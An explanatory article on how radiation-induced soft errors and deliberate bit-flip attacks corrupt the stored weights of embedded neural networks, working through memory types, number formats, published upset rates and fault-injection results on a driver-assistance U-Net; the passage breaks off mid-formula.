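# Targeted bit-flip attacks and random soft errors in embedded neural networks: how they differ, and why attacks are considered improbable

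## How a network is stored on a device, and what one flipped bit changes

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers. Most are weights, which multiply the values passing through the network. The rest are mainly biases, which are added to the results, and normalization values, which keep the results within a convenient range. Training sets these numbers, usually on a large computer, and the device that runs the finished network stores them and reads them as needed. Each number is stored as a row of bits in a memory chip. If one of those bits changes, the device keeps computing with the altered number.

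Background radiation flips bits at random, while an attacker can choose to flip the bits that do the most harm. Engineers who put networks into small or specialised devices often test only for random flips, using a fault injection campaign, which repeatedly flips bits in a model and records the effect on its output. Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024), in *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, gave as their reason that targeted attacks on embedded systems "would be very improbable". How far that judgement holds depends a good deal on the device, since "embedded system" is a broad term.

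### From microcontrollers to vehicle computers

An embedded system is a computer built into a product to do a particular job, usually with software that one team develops alongside the hardware. A car with driver assistance contains one, and a doorbell may too, but the two have little in common as places to store a neural network.

A microcontroller, at the small end of the range, is a whole computer on one chip. *TensorFlow Lite Micro* (David, Duke and colleagues, 2020) puts the typical price at less than a few dollars. It describes a big embedded system as having a few megabytes of flash, which keeps its contents without power, and at most one megabyte of SRAM, the fast working memory that loses its contents when the power goes. A small one has a few hundred kilobytes or less of the two combined. A microcontroller may also lack features that are standard on a desktop computer, including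 an operating system, a file system and circuits for floating-point arithmetic. The networks can be tiny as well. In tests of the software engine *MicroFlow* (2024), a network that predicts a sine wave ran on an 8-bit chip, the ATmega328, in 13.6 kilobytes of flash and 1.7 kilobytes of RAM.

A device without a file system has no model file to open, so TensorFlow Lite Micro, the framework that David and colleagues describe, turns the model into a source file containing one long array of data, which the developer compiles into the program. (The parent framework, TensorFlow Lite, is now called LiteRT, according to *EdgeMark* (2025).) Weights, biases and program code therefore lie side by side in flash. *Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference on Embedded Microcontrollers* (2025) accordingly counts the weights and the compiled program as flash usage, and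 the stack, the scratch buffers and the activations (the intermediate values of a single run) as RAM usage.

More powerful devices, such as Nvidia's Jetson boards, are small computers with a graphics processor that run Linux and work from DRAM, a dense memory that stores each bit as a small electric charge. Such a board typically keeps the model as a file in flash storage, copies it into DRAM when the application starts, and computes from the copy. Some of these boards lack ECC, the error-correcting code that lets memory detect or repair a limited number of flips. *Aegis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the Nvidia Nano and the Jetson AGX Xavier as examples.

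On an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), a chip whose circuit the engineer defines after manufacture, a flip can corrupt a weight or alter the circuit that does the arithmetic. Configuration memory holds the definition of the circuit, while flip-flops and blocks of RAM inside the circuit hold data, including the network's weights if the design keeps them on the chip. Some FPGA boards also run Linux. Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024), in *Designing DNNs for a trade-off between robustness and processing performance*, used AMD's KV260 board, on which a four-core ARM processor running Linux shares a chip with programmable logic. Boards of this type usually keep a large network in DRAM, and the programmable logic fetches the weights in portions.

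Vehicle computers use the same parts. The network in both papers by Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues is a U-Net, which assigns each pixel of an image to a class such as road, vegetation or sky. They developed it for driver assistance and autonomous driving on embedded graphics processors and FPGAs. It has 31.14 million parameters and takes up 118.77 megabytes, far more than any microcontroller offers. Pruning, which removes the filters that contribute least, and a more compact number format reduce it to 0.31 megabytes. At that size, the parameters alone would fit into the flash memory of a modest microcontroller.

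The type of memory also determines how long a wrong bit lasts. A wrong activation lasts only until the next run overwrites it. A wrong weight in DRAM affects every run until the application reloads the model, which may not happen for months on a device that stays on. A wrong weight in flash survives a restart and stays until someone reprograms the chip.

### Float32 and int8

Training normally produces numbers in 32-bit floating point, or float32, which works like scientific notation in base two. Engineers count the bits from 0 on the right to 31 on the left. Bit 31 gives the sign. Bits 30 to 23 form the exponent, a whole number from 0 to 255, and bits 22 to 0 form the fraction. For ordinary numbers the value is

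± 1.fraction × 2^(exponent − 127).

An exponent of 255 stands for infinity if the fraction is zero, and for NaN ("not a number") if the fraction has any other value. A computer returns NaN for zero divided by zero.

On small devices engineers usually convert the network to 8-bit integers (int8), a step called quantization. It cuts the memory for the weights to a quarter, and it suits processors that have no floating-point circuits. Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, set out the scheme that TensorFlow Lite adopted:

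r = S(q − Z).

Here r is the real number, q the stored integer, S a scale shared by a whole array of numbers, and Z the integer that represents zero. For weights, Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* sets Z to 0 and limits q to the range from −127 to 127. It represents q in two's complement, the usual code for signed integers. The lower seven bits represent 64, 32, 16 and so on down to 1, and the top bit represents −128. NVIDIA's *Working with Quantized Types* lists 4-bit integers as well as 8-bit ones.

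A quantized model is rarely 8-bit throughout, because the biases usually remain 32-bit integers (int32). To compute one output value, the processor multiplies many pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds up the products. The sum soon outgrows 8 bits, so the processor keeps it in a 32-bit accumulator and adds the bias there. Jacob and colleagues therefore give the bias the accumulator's format, with a scale equal to the weights' scale times the inputs' scale, so the processor can add it without conversion. They also use 32 bits for precision, because each bias is added to many output values, and a rounding error in it shifts them all in the same direction and reduces accuracy. The larger format adds little memory, since biases make up a tiny fraction of the parameters. Some tools depart from this convention. AMD's Vitis AI stores biases in 8 bits, and when Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues compared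 the two schemes, the overall segmentation score of their network changed by less than 0.08.

Conversion software often removes normalization values before the network reaches the device. Batch normalization, the common form, turns a layer's result x into γ(x − μ)/√v + β, where μ and v are the mean and variance from the training data and γ and β are constants learned in training. Since all four values are fixed after training, the software can multiply the layer's weights by γ/√v and merge the rest into its bias. This is called folding, and Jacob and colleagues do it before they quantize. An unfolded float32 model keeps the normalization values in memory along with the weights.

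### Three flips

The table shows three stored numbers before and after one bit flips. In the two float32 rows, spaces separate the sign, exponent and fraction, and the flipped bit is bit 30. In the int8 row, the flipped bit is the top bit, bit 7.

| Stored number | Bits before | Bits after | New number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (float32) | 0 01111011 10011001100110011001101 | 0 11111011 10011001100110011001101 | about 3.4 × 10³⁷ |
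| 1.5 (float32) | 0 01111111 10000000000000000000000 | 0 11111111 10000000000000000000000 | NaN |
| 3 (int8) | 00000011 | 10000011 | −125 |

Float32 stores 0.1 as 1.6 × 2⁻⁴, with 123 in the exponent field. Bit 30 is the top bit of that field and is worth 128, so flipping it from 0 to 1 changes the field to 251 and the number to 1.6 × 2¹²⁴, a tenth of the largest number the format can represent. Flipping other exponent bits changes 0.1 far less. Setting bit 25, which is 0, gives 1.6, and clearing bit 29, which is 1, gives a number that is effectively zero.

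The exponent field of 1.5 is 127. Flipping its top bit adds 128, which gives the reserved value 255, and because the fraction is not zero, the result is NaN. The same flip would turn 1 into infinity, because its fraction is zero. Every sum or product that involves NaN is also NaN, so the fault tends to spread from layer to layer.

Every float32 number with a magnitude below 2 has a 0 in bit 30, and Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues point out that this includes most of a network's parameters. Flipping that bit turns any of these numbers except zero into an enormous number, infinity or NaN. For magnitudes of 2 or more, the bit is 1, and flipping it shrinks the number to almost nothing, which usually does less harm. Numbers with magnitudes between 1 and 2 become NaN. In the unpruned U-Net, the γ values of batch normalization lie between 0.1 and 2, and many are close to 1. Folding batch normalization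 removes these values but moves other parameters into the range between 1 and 2. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues found that none of the first layer's 32 biases exceeded 1 in magnitude before folding, but 8 were between 1 and 2 afterwards.

The int8 flip causes a smaller error. The number 3 is stored as 2 + 1, and setting the top bit adds −128, which gives −125. If the scale S is 0.01, the weight changes from 0.03 to −1.25. That is a large error for one weight, but it is bounded, because flipping the top bit always moves the stored number by exactly 128 steps. Jacob and colleagues fit the scale to the smallest and largest weights in the array, so the damaged weight is rarely larger in magnitude than the largest weight already there. At worst, a stored 0 becomes −128, one step outside the permitted range. No int8 pattern represents infinity or NaN.

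This ceiling does not apply to the int32 biases. One bias in the last layer of the quantized U-Net is 300, and flipping bit 30 changes it to 1,073,742,124. The other biases in that layer range from −25,983 to 2,355. The scales are also a weak point in theory, because a wrong scale distorts every weight that shares it. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues did not inject faults into the scales, partly because a model stores so few of them.

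### Strikes and attacks

At ground level, neutrons from cosmic rays and alpha particles from traces of radioactive material in the chip can disturb random memory cells, at rates that depend on the type and amount of memory. This causes a soft error, which changes stored data without damaging the hardware. The standards body JEDEC writes that soft errors "require no more than re-reading or re-writing to correct". A single event upset is a soft error caused by one particle strike, and it may flip one bit or several neighbouring ones.

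A random bit flip usually misses the bit that would do the most damage. A strike that flips one bit of a float32 parameter has a 1 in 32 chance of hitting bit 30. In 23 cases out of 32 it hits the fraction, where a flip changes an ordinary number by at most half its value. In an int8 weight, the chance of hitting the top bit is higher, at 1 in 8, but the damage is smaller, as described above. Which parameter the strike hits is also random. The unpruned U-Net occupies about 250 million bits when its weights are stored in 8 bits each, and many of those weights hardly affect the result.

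A bit-flip attack deliberately changes stored bits of a network, or of the code that runs it, to make the network fail. Each flip changes a parameter's value just as a random flip would, but the attacker chooses the parameter and the bit within it. Physical methods include Rowhammer, which flips bits in DRAM by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows, and laser pulses. According to *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021), a laser pulse can flip a cell of SRAM, but in a microcontroller's flash it corrupts a bit only while the processor reads it. Rewriting the data undoes an attacker's flip, as it does a soft error, but the attacker may repeat the attack.

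Much of the attack literature uses the word "targeted" in a narrow sense. Wang and colleagues call an attack targeted if it forces a particular answer, either for one specific input or for any input that carries a trigger pattern, while the network handles all other inputs as before. They call an attack untargeted if it ruins the network's accuracy as a whole. They cite an attack that cuts an image classifier's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1% by flipping 13 carefully selected bits out of 93 million. Under their definition this attack is untargeted, even though random strikes would practically never hit those 13 bits.

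Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues seem to use the wider meaning when they call targeted attacks improbable. They use the word "targeted" in the narrow sense when surveying earlier work, but their sentence about improbability contrasts targeted attacks with randomized fault injection, which only makes sense if "targeted" means that somebody chose the bits. From here on, a targeted bit-flip attack is an attack on bits chosen for the damage they do, whether the damage is general failure or one wrong answer. Attacks that aim at a particular answer are called output-specific attacks.

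## How often radiation flips a bit in the stored weights

The average time between radiation-induced bit flips in the weights of the unpruned U-Net may be anywhere from eight months to more than a thousand years, depending mainly on the type of memory. One published estimate, five flips an hour, is far outside this range, probably because of an error in units.

### How a particle upsets a memory cell

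A charged particle that passes through silicon knocks electrons loose along its track. According to *When Single Event Upset Meets Deep Neural Networks* (Yan, Shi and colleagues, 2019), one terminal of a nearby transistor collects part of the freed charge, and the resulting voltage pulse can change the stored bit. An SRAM cell consists of two small circuits, each of which holds the other in its current state. If the pulse is strong enough to flip one, the other flips too, and the wrong value is then as stable as the original.

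Alpha particles are charged and can flip a bit directly. Neutrons have no charge and can flip a bit only by hitting an atomic nucleus in the chip, which then releases charged fragments. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues point out that slow neutrons can also cause flips if the chip contains boron-10, which captures them and breaks apart. Yan and colleagues note that manufacturers can reduce alpha particles by choosing purer packaging, but neutrons are hard to shield against.

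DRAM fails somewhat differently. Its cells constantly leak charge, so the chip refreshes them at short intervals. Matana Luza, Ruospo and colleagues (2021), in *Emulating the Effects of Radiation-Induced Soft-Errors*, placed a 64-megabit DRAM chip in a neutron beam and found both ordinary flips and stuck bits, which returned the same value whatever the tester wrote. The researchers suggest that both occur because the particle makes the cell leak faster, so that it loses its charge before the next refresh. A permanently stuck bit is hardware damage and therefore not a soft error.

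Flash, where microcontrollers usually keep their weights, is much less sensitive. On the Altera community forum, NazrulNaim_Intel, a contributor from Intel, called it "relatively immune" to neutrons and alpha particles at ground level and said its bit-flip rate is so small that it is difficult to measure. This is a forum reply and gives no figure, but it suggests that a small device's weights are safest in flash.

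Radiation flips bits more often at higher altitudes because cosmic rays produce neutrons high in the atmosphere and the air below absorbs most of them. Wang and Agrawal's older projection for FPGAs shows upsets per day rising with altitude. By a common rule of thumb, the neutron flux at an airliner's cruising altitude is about 300 times the sea-level value. In orbit, protons and heavy ions become the main cause of upsets, so a rate measured with neutrons no longer applies.

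### Rates from neutron beams and from chips in use

Manufacturers state soft error rates in FIT (failures in time), the expected number of failures in a billion device-hours. For memory, they give FIT per megabit. At 1 FIT per megabit, one megabit has a soft error about every 114,000 years on average.

Nobody can wait that long, and at sea level in New York, the usual reference site, only about 13 fast neutrons cross each square centimetre per hour. Matana Luza and colleagues therefore used ChipIr, a British beamline with about a billion times the natural flux. In roughly 45 hours their chip received as many neutrons as it would in seven million years outdoors. They converted the count of flips in two steps:

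cross section per bit = flips / (neutrons per cm² × bits)

FIT per megabit = cross section × 1,048,576 × 10⁹ × 13

The cross section, which is the effective area each bit presents to the neutrons, was 2.86 × 10⁻¹⁷ cm². This gives 0.39 FIT per megabit, and stuck bits added another 0.20 FIT per megabit.

The accuracy of the conversion depends on the beam. According to *A Terrestrial SER Estimation Methodology* (Abe, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023), testers generally need either a beam with a range of energies similar to the natural one or measurements at four or more different single energies. A published rate may also come from a different chip. The memory maker Cypress typically tests the largest memory of each design and applies the result to the others, according to an application note from Infineon.

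AMD, which makes FPGAs, measures upset rates both ways and publishes the results in its *Device Reliability Report* (2025), which it updates twice a year. The chapter *SEU and Soft Error Rate Measurements* lists cross sections from a beam at Los Alamos alongside real-time rates, which AMD measured on chips running normally at various places and altitudes and then adjusted to conditions in New York. The two methods agree fairly well. For the block RAM of the UltraScale+ family, the beam cross section gives about 13 FIT per megabit under the formula above, and the real-time rate is 15.

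The table applies several measured rates to the 249 megabits of the unpruned 8-bit U-Net. Block RAM and UltraRAM are types of SRAM inside an FPGA, and the figure in nanometres identifies the manufacturing generation. AMD's rates are the real-time ones. Alpha particles add another 7 FIT per megabit for UltraScale+ block RAM.

| Memory | FIT per megabit | Average time between flips in 249 megabits |
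|---|---|---|
| Block RAM, Virtex-5 (65 nm) | 692 | 8 months |
| Block RAM, Artix 7 (28 nm) | 72 | 6 years |
| Block RAM, UltraScale+ (16 nm) | 15 | 31 years |
| UltraRAM, Versal (7 nm) | 2 | 230 years |
| DRAM chip of Matana Luza and colleagues | 0.39 | 1,200 years |

In AMD's figures, the upset rate for block RAM rose from 484 FIT per megabit in the 90 nm Virtex-4 to 692 at 65 nm, then fell by a factor of 46 by 16 nm. The early rise is in line with Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues, who write that miniaturization and lower voltages make the problem worse, and with Wang and Agrawal, who expected upsets to double between the 130 and 90 nm generations. The rate could later fall because a smaller cell, though it needs less charge to flip, is also a smaller target and collects less of the charge that a particle frees. Newer chips contain more memory, so the rate for a whole chip has fallen less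 than the rate per megabit.

These rates count events, and one event may flip several bits. In the DRAM test, Matana Luza and colleagues saw block errors, each of which could affect up to 2,048 addresses of 16 bits. They attribute these errors to a temporary malfunction in the circuits that serve a whole column of memory. For the entire chip, block errors occurred at 0.58 FIT, compared with about 25 for single flips and 13 for stuck bits. Roughly one event in 65 was therefore a block error. Multi-bit events can make up a much larger share in space. When heavy ions strike a modern FPGA, upsets of two neighbouring cells can be about as common as upsets of one.

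### One flip in 23 years

The expected rate for a network follows from a short formula:

upsets per hour = FIT per megabit × megabits / 10⁹

Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues assume 20 FIT per megabit, based on the 2023 edition of AMD's report. That is a reasonable value for a recent FPGA, since the real-time and alpha rates for UltraScale+ block RAM add up to 22. For the unpruned U-Net, with 31.14 million parameters of 8 bits each, the formula gives

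20 × 249 / 10⁹ ≈ 0.000005 upsets per hour,

which is five in a million hours, or one in about 23 years of continuous operation. The pruned network has 0.31 million parameters, or about 2.5 megabits, and would have one upset in about 2,300 years.

The paper gives rates of 5 upsets per hour for the unpruned network and 0.05 for the pruned one, both in its analysis of multiple flips and in its conclusions. These rates are a million times higher than its own inputs give. The discrepancy may come from entering the number of bits in the formula instead of the number of megabits, which produces exactly 5 and 0.05. At the lower rates, the unpruned network would accumulate 1,000 upsets in about 23,000 years rather than the paper's 8.3 days, and the pruned one in about 2.3 million years rather than 2.3 years.

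The journal version appeared in the *Journal of Systems Architecture* in September 2024. The University of the Basque Country's repository lists it under Gutiérrez Zaballa, Basterrechea Oyarzabal and Echanove Arias (2024), and the record shows no correction.

The discrepancy does not affect the fault injection results, because they depend on how many flips the researchers injected and not on how long radiation would take to cause them. It does change which results describe normal operation. The researchers injected up to 2,000 flips at a time, but a single device at ground level will seldom have even one.

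For the unpruned network, 20 FIT per megabit is probably too high. A mid-sized UltraScale+ chip, the ZU9EG, has roughly 33 megabits of block RAM, so most of a 249-megabit network would have to be stored in DRAM. At the DRAM rate that Matana Luza and colleagues measured, the average time between bit flips rises from 23 years to about 1,200. The pruned network fits in block RAM, so the assumed rate is appropriate for it.

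Five upsets an hour would be correct for a fleet of a million devices, all running the unpruned network around the clock. AMD's *Reliability Estimation* explains that deploying 1,000 units makes the FIT of the whole deployment 1,000 times higher but doesn't change the chance that a particular unit fails. The chance that one unit suffers a second error also depends only on that unit's rate.

Suppose that a million cars each run the unpruned network for an hour a day, in memory with an upset rate of 20 FIT per megabit, and load a fresh copy at every start. The manufacturer can expect about 1,800 upsets a year across the fleet, nearly all in different cars. Any one car has about a 1 in 550 chance of an upset that year, and the upset would last only until the next start.

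### A cited rate of 4,800 FIT per megabit

In their introduction, Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues cite another rate: a bit of SRAM exposed to terrestrial neutrons has a probability of 1.33 × 10⁻²⁴ of flipping in one nanosecond. An hour has 3.6 × 10¹² nanoseconds, so the conversion is

1.33 × 10⁻²⁴ × 3.6 × 10¹² × 10⁶ bits × 10⁹ hours ≈ 4,800 FIT per megabit.

This rate is 240 times the one the same paper uses later, but it would still cause only one upset in the unpruned U-Net about every five weeks.

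Yan and colleagues cite the same number, and both papers credit it to Hirokawa and colleagues, who presented a machine learning method for estimating soft error rates at a 2016 conference. Neither citing paper names the chip or its supply voltage, so the reason for the high value is uncertain. The technology's age alone is unlikely to explain it, because the highest rate for any generation in AMD's tables is 692. A very low supply voltage might explain it, because the cell then holds less charge. A conversion error is also possible.

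Yan and colleagues also say that a network with more than 10 million parameters has a chance of "as high as 10%" of at least one flip in a month, and Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues repeat the figure. But this figure does not follow from the rate. For 10 million 32-bit parameters, Yan and colleagues' formula gives about 1.1 expected flips a month, or about a 67% chance of at least one. A 10% chance would correspond to about 450 FIT per megabit, close to AMD's figure for 90 nm block RAM. For a current chip, the manufacturer's measured rate is a better starting point than either number.

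### Memory and logic outside the weights

Counting only upsets in the weights underestimates how often radiation disturbs the device. On an FPGA, the largest omission is the configuration memory, which defines the circuit. *Single Event Effects Assessment of UltraScale+ MPSoC Systems under Atmospheric Radiation* (2023) attributes the ZU9EG chip's vulnerability to neutrons mainly to its large amount of SRAM. The chip has about 212 megabits of configuration memory, which at AMD's real-time rate of 5 FIT per megabit gives roughly 1,000 FIT, or one upset in about 110 years.

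Most of those upsets are harmless because a typical design leaves much of the chip's wiring unused. AMD estimates that one configuration upset in 20 causes a functional error, and that the share never exceeds one in ten. At one in 20, configuration upsets cause functional errors at a rate of about 50 FIT, which equals the upset rate for all the weights of the pruned U-Net at 20 FIT per megabit. An engineer who counted only the weights would therefore miss about half of the relevant upsets.

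Radiation also causes errors in activations and in the processor's own circuits. An activation is exposed only from when the processor writes it until its last use, so a buffer of activations contributes fewer errors than the same amount of memory filled with weights. In *Thales*, Tyagi, Gan and colleagues study flip-flops, the small storage elements inside the logic, and assume that error-correcting codes or parity bits already protect the larger memories. They injected faults evenly across a simulated accelerator, a processor specialised for neural networks, and recorded which values each fault reached. Values in the last layer of a network were about a hundred times less likely to be hit than values in earlier layers, which are slower and keep their data in the flip-flops for longer. A small share of the flip-flops control the order of operations instead of holding network data, and a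 flip in one of them can crash the accelerator.

### The Airbus A320 recall of 2025

Random corruption can force action across a fleet even when it is rare on each machine. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancun to Newark suddenly lost altitude, and at least 15 passengers went to hospital, according to WHYY's *Airlines work to fix software glitch on A320 aircraft* (2025). Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) said its analysis of the event had shown that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". Kammel and Philip (2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft might need a fix.

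An emergency directive from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency required airlines to install a serviceable version of the elevator and aileron computer, which moves control surfaces on the tail and wings, before the first flight on 30 November, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025). For most aircraft, the fix was to return to earlier software. American Machinist's *Airbus Recalls 6,000 A320 Jets* (2025) reports that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix by 1 December.

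The affected flight computer runs no neural network, but the suspected fault is of the same kind as a flipped weight. SIDC, a Belgian centre that monitors the Sun, treats the case as a single event upset. Whether the Sun caused it is less certain. The powerful solar eruption that sent protons to ground level that autumn occurred on 11 November, twelve days after the incident, so it cannot have been the cause. The ordinary background of cosmic-ray neutrons at cruising altitude can also flip a bit.

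## What random flips do to a network's output

Most single bit flips in a network's parameters change its output little or not at all, but a small minority ruin it. In the float32 version of the U-Net, nearly all the damage comes from one of the 32 bit positions. After quantization, the damage comes mainly from the biases, which make up roughly 7,000 of the network's 31 million parameters.

### How a fault injection campaign works

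In a fault-injection campaign, an engineer first runs the trained network without faults on a set of test inputs and saves the outputs as a reference. A program then flips a random bit in a random parameter, runs the same inputs again and compares the new outputs with the reference. It restores the bit before the next trial, so each trial measures the effect of one fault. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues used TensorFI2, a software tool they adapted to large and quantized models.

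Testing every bit is practical only for small networks. Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, estimated that a complete test of VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, would take 942 days on their equipment. Engineers therefore test a random sample from each layer. This formula gives the number of flips they need:

n = N / (1 + e² (N − 1) / (t² p (1 − p)))

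Here N is the number of possible faults in the layer (parameters times bits per parameter), e is the margin of error, and p is the share of flips that cause a failure. The constant t depends on the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95%. Nobody knows p in advance, so engineers usually set it to 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For a margin of 2.5 percentage points, n levels off at

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.025² ≈ 1,537,

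however large the layer is. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues injected 1,550.

The margin applies to the layer as a whole. If 1,550 flips are spread evenly across 12 bit positions, each position gets about 129, and its margin can be as wide as 8.6 points.

### The U-Net in float32

Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues injected 155,000 single flips, 1,550 in each of the network's 100 parameter sets (for example, all the weights or all the biases of one layer). A trial round over all 32 bit positions had shown noticeable effects only from bit 20 up, so the main campaign covered bits 20 to 31.

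The researchers used ten test images that represent a range of driving conditions, and they counted an error if any pixel changed class. The error rate is the percentage of pixels that changed. This criterion is strict because a changed pixel at the edge of a bush counts as much as one in the road, and a change counts even if it corrects a mistake.

Flips in bit 30, the top exponent bit, caused by far the most errors. They usually produce an enormous number, and its sign largely determines whether it reaches the output. The U-Net uses ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so only a hugely positive value continues past the next ReLU. Layers with many positive biases therefore had high error rates. In the convolution just before the output layer, 30 of the 32 biases are positive, compared with 6 of 64 in one of the early layers.

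Batch normalization's scale values, γ, were the most sensitive parameters. Those above 1 become NaN, which ReLU does not stop, so the whole output map is wrong. Those below 1 become enormous, and batch normalization also divides by √v, which is usually well below 1, so the result tends to overflow to infinity.

The effect of a flip also depends on where in the network it occurs. The first half of a U-Net, the encoder, condenses the image step by step, and the second half, the decoder, expands it again. Skip connections copy the results of early layers directly to late ones, so an error in an early layer reaches the output through these connections as well as through the deeper layers. The deepest layers hold most of the parameters, but their weights are so small that they contribute almost nothing to the result. Flips there did little harm unless they hit a γ and produced NaN.

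The last layer is simple enough to calculate by hand. It has six biases, one for each class, and every pixel gets the class with the highest score. All six biases are smaller than 1 in magnitude. If bit 30 flips in a positive bias, that class wins everywhere, and every pixel that belonged to another class changes. If it flips in a negative bias, that class never wins, and only its own pixels change. From the share of each class in the fault-free output, Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues predicted an average error of

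(0 + 55.09 + 4.41 + 73.05 + 7.47 + 83.73) / 6 ≈ 37.3%.

The campaign measured 34%. The researchers attributed the difference to the random draw, which did not hit the six biases equally often. Six biases with 12 bit positions each allow only 72 different flips, so testing each one once would have been faster and given an exact figure.

Folding batch normalization removed the γ values, and with them the highest error rates. Flips in the deepest layers then caused no errors, but flips in the enlarged convolution biases caused errors more often than before.

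### The U-Net after quantization

In the quantized network, flips in the 8-bit weights had minimal effect outside the first layer. The 32-bit biases were far more sensitive. Flips below bit 9 caused no errors, flips in bits 9 to 12 caused very few, and most errors came from flips in bit 17 and above. The largest biases in the layers that matter are around 2¹⁷, so a flip above bit 17 produces a value far outside the normal range. Once a bias is large enough to decide the result by itself, flipping a higher bit makes no further difference. In the last layer, flips in bits 17 to 30 changed 37.64% of pixels on average, which is about what the same reasoning predicts for bit 30 in float32.

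Flipping the sign bit of those last-layer biases changed 88% of pixels, although Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues had calculated 62.94%. They again attribute the difference to the uneven draw, but with about 48 flips at that position, chance would rarely shift the average by more than 10 points. Overflow is another possible cause. The flip moves the bias close to the limit of the 32-bit range, and adding the layer's other products can push the total past that limit, where it wraps round to the opposite sign. This would reverse whether the class wins at a given pixel.

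A random flip seldom hits a bias, because the 7,000 biases, at 32 bits each, occupy only about one in 1,100 of the unpruned network's bits. Many of the biases are also in the insensitive deep layers.

### Pruning and multiple flips

Pruning made the U-Net more vulnerable to each flip, both in float32 and after quantization. The removed filters had very small weights, so damage to them rarely mattered. Without them, a random flip is more likely to hit a parameter the network needs. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues noted in their paper on robustness and processing performance that pruning also increases the share of parameters between 1 and 2, where flipping bit 30 produces NaN, because the removed channels contained mostly values near zero.

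But a network with 99% fewer parameters also receives far fewer flips. Outside the deepest layers, pruning cut the number of biases from about 2,400 to 730. If these biases are about equally sensitive in both networks, radiation would damage the pruned one about a third as often in the same type of memory, even though each flip is more dangerous. The researchers caution that the balance also depends on the circuit design and device.

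To see how damage accumulates, Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues also injected between 1 and 2,000 random flips at once into the quantized networks. They tested 13 flip counts and repeated each test 150 times. The unpruned network was quite robust, which is plausible because 1,000 random flips hit fewer than one bias on average. Error rates were considerably higher in the pruned network, where about 100 flips are enough to hit a bias.

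### Bounded activation functions

ReLU has no upper limit, so it lets an enormous positive value through. *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2025) compares ReLU with the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, and the hard sigmoid, which approximates that curve with straight lines. The output of both sigmoid functions always lies between 0 and 1.

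| | ReLU | Sigmoid | Hard sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error, float32 | 4.21% | 2.55% | 2.30% |
| Mean error after pruning | 6.16% | 2.87% | 3.36% |
| Mean error after pruning and quantization | 0.76% | 0.14% | 0.24% |
| Parameters after pruning (millions) | 0.32 | 1.38 | 1.47 |
| Images per second on the KV260 board | 22.68 | 0.59 | 19.83 |

The mean error of 4.21% probably overstates the effect of a random strike on the float32 network. The average seems to cover only the sign and exponent bits, since the study omits the fraction bits from its charts as negligible. With ReLU, flips of bit 30 changed 35.45% of pixels on average. Averaged over the nine sign and exponent bits, these flips alone account for 3.94 of the 4.21 percentage points. The average also appears to give each parameter set equal weight, so the six biases of the last layer count as much as the millions of weights in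 a deep layer.

The bounded activation functions limit the effect of large numbers but not of NaN. With the hard sigmoid, flips of bit 30 changed 15.02% of pixels on average, and 11.42% of parameters lay between 1 and 2, where the flip gives NaN, so NaN probably caused most of the remaining errors. With ReLU, the flips changed 35.45% of pixels on average, but only 8.12% of parameters lay in that range, so large finite values and infinities must have caused much of the damage.

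Some of the bounded networks' advantage after pruning may come from redundancy, which also reduces the effect of flips, because they kept more than four times as many parameters as the ReLU network. The bounded networks did worse in the last layer, where flipping bit 30 of a bias changed 70% of pixels with the sigmoid and 53% with the hard sigmoid, compared with 34% with ReLU. This is mainly because more of the bounded networks' biases are positive.

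Bounded activation functions have drawbacks even when no bits flip. Training took 1,000 passes through the data instead of 200, and the overall segmentation score fell from 94.71 with ReLU to 92.02 with the hard sigmoid. The sigmoid version was very slow because the board's accelerator cannot compute that function, so it has to run on the processor.

### The single-bit census of 2019

Hong and colleagues drew attention to the fragility of float32 networks five years before the U-Net campaign. They examined 19 image classifiers and called a parameter vulnerable if flipping at least one of its bits reduced accuracy by more than 10% relative to the original. In their eight smallest models, which recognize handwritten digits, they flipped every bit of every parameter. In the largest, they flipped only bit 30, which they call the "31st bit" because they count from 1, in samples of 20,000 parameters.

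In 18 of the 19 models, between 41% and 51% of parameters were vulnerable. The share is close to half because ReLU usually neutralizes damage to negative weights. The exception used PReLU, a variant that lets negative values through, and 99% of its parameters were vulnerable. In the five models where the researchers compared flip directions, only flips from 0 to 1 did serious damage.

The share of random flips that do serious damage is much smaller than the share of parameters that are vulnerable, because the damage depends mostly on which bit flips. In VGG16, 42.1% of parameters were vulnerable, but a random flip has only a 1 in 32 chance of hitting bit 30. Hong and colleagues therefore estimated that at least 1.3% of random flips would do serious damage.

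We can infer little about today's quantized networks from the result. Hong and colleagues also tested an 8-bit version of LeNet-5, a small digit recognizer, and found no vulnerable parameters among 62,600. Their conversion stored every parameter in 8 bits, so the model had none of the 32-bit biases that made the quantized U-Net vulnerable. Engineers who assume that int8 networks are robust should check whether their software stores biases in 8 bits or 32.

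### Expected error by number format

The difference between formats also follows from arithmetic. Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, derived the expected squared error of a layer's output if every stored bit flips independently with probability p. For a B-bit integer weight w multiplied by an input x, and a small p, the error is approximately

p × (4^B − 1)/3 × x².

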